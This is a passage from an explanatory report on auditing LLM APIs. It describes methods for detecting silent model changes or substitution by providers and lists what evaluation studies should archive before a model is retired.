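| Wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | $146 | 67% |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | $332 | 88% |
| Log probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 92% |

The lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, so the clear advantage is the lower price. Log probabilities did better on the smallest changes and could reveal a single training step on a single example. All three methods struggled with a common kind of training that changes the weights only very slightly.

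Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each one model offered by one provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 in open-weight models and three in closed models, including xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method can't show whether a provider altered the model itself or only the software and chips that run it.

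The team found no changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, including a GPT-4o snapshot that it followed for about six months. This supports OpenAI's promise, but only for models that return log probabilities and only for changes large enough to pass a strict threshold. The 19 endpoints add up to 6.9 years of observation. By the same reasoning as for perfect scores, finding no changes is still compatible with a rate of about 3/6.9, or 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

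### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) covers APIs that do not return log probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the response. At a very low temperature, even a tiny change in the model is enough to change which one the model returns.

Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 40%, and an update changes these to 41% and 39%. At a temperature of 1, the model still picks the two about equally often. At a temperature of 0.01, the software raises the probabilities to the power of 100, which turns a ratio of 41 to 39 into about 148 to 1, so the model picks the first token more than 99% of the time. If the probabilities had been 60% and 30%, an equally small update would not have changed the model's answer at this temperature, and the tester would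 not have noticed it.

The tester sends many random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin's team then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to establish the normal pattern, and three times each at every later check. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, an unchanged model gives the same answer all three times in 25% of checks. This happens on all five prompts in the same check only about 0.1% of the time, so that result is a strong sign that the model has changed.

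In tests on nine small open-weight models, the method reached a detection score of 90% and cost about $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative reached 88% and cost $67. Chauvin's team also searched 131 commercial endpoints and found nearly tied prompts on 78% of them. It had separately monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, during which eight changed. Checking these endpoints hourly would cost an average of $0.52 each per year. The host Together AI had announced one of the eight changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, although the old name specified an exact version.

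Neither method suits the leading closed models of late 2026. Most return no log probabilities and ignore or reject a temperature of zero. When the reasoning is hidden, the tester also can't see the first token the model produces. The search also left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 for input and $10 for output. For such models, outsiders have to compare whole answers or repeat a benchmark, which costs more and misses small changes.

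### Why a substitution audit needs a reference copy

All of these methods test whether a model has changed over time. If a provider has served the wrong model from the first day, the methods will detect no change. To detect this kind of substitution, the auditor needs answers known to come from the right model.

An auditor can download a copy of an open-weight model and compare its answers with the API's. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the API once and to their own copy many times. They score all the answers by how likely their copy is to produce them, and note where the API's answer ranks. Over many prompts, the ranks are spread evenly if the two models are the same, so if the API's answers rank too often near one end, the provider is serving something else.

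Nobody outside the developer and its hosting partners has a copy of a closed model. An auditor can compare the developer's API with another service that sells the same model, such as Amazon's, but a difference would not show which of them is wrong.

Without a copy of the model, the available ways to check which model a provider is serving are weak. A model asked to identify itself usually gives only its family and developer, and a hidden instruction can make it claim to be another model. Cai and colleagues tested whether classifiers could recognise quantized models, whose weights have been rounded to save memory and computing time. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks did little better, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on MMLU and a quantized version scoring 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send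 only those to the genuine model.

Even with a reference copy, a test can fail to detect a substituted model. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the responses with answers from a quantized model, the word-matching test detected the change no more often than it raised false alarms. Differences in software can also make an honest provider look suspicious. In 100 trials at temperature zero, the answers from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from the team's own copies of two open-weight models.

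Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware. Some recent chips can run a model in a protected area and certify which software and weights they have loaded. In a trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the system's throughput by less than 3%. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights, which is a short code calculated from them. Customers could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that they had not changed. But this works only if the provider agrees to it.

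### What a study should archive

Because testers can't keep a copy of the model, they should keep a full record of what it did.

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| Snapshot name, and any version name that the API returns | A general name may have pointed to several versions |
| Date and time of every request | Readers can compare them with faults that the developer discloses later |
| Service used, and the software version of any product | In August 2025, far fewer requests were misrouted on Amazon's cloud |
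| All settings, including those left at their defaults | Defaults can change, as reasoning effort did in Claude Code |
| Every prompt exactly as sent, with system prompt and worked examples | Others can give the same test to another model |
| Every answer in full, including refusals, errors and the reason each response ended | Others can mark the answers again and count these cases separately |
| Answer key, grading program and, if a model did the grading, its snapshot, instructions and decisions | A grading model can change or disappear too |

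Current practice falls well short of this. Only 29 of the 85 articles that Angermeir and colleagues reviewed reported the temperature, and 50 described the prompts. Even among articles that had received an official badge for reusable research materials, about half no longer met the badge's requirements a year later.

Publishing the full test record would reveal the held-out questions. A tester can instead store the record with a trusted archive and publish only its cryptographic hash, which lets others confirm later that nobody has altered the record.

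### What remains checkable after retirement

Readers with a complete archive can still check every claim that depends only on the recorded answers. They can recalculate the variant drop and its standard error, correct a faulty answer key, and look for wrong answers that repeat the solution to the original problem. Suppose that, in a study of 1,000 pairs, a model solved the original but failed the variant in 80 pairs and did the reverse in 30, a drop of 5 points. If a reader discovers that the key was wrong and 15 of the 80 variant answers were right, the drop shrinks to 3.5 points. Readers can also give the same questions to a newer model and compare its answers with the archived ones question by question.

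Once a model is retired, testers can't ask it anything new. If they tried each problem only once, nobody can measure how much the answers would have varied. Nobody can find out whether the answers that were cut off would have been correct with a higher token limit, whether the model would have solved a clearer version of an ambiguous variant, or whether it could have completed the original questions from memory. The archived answers also don't prove which model wrote them, so readers have to trust the testers and the provider. Testers who know that a model is about to be retired should therefore run the repeated tries, the contamination probes and a reserve of extra variants before then.
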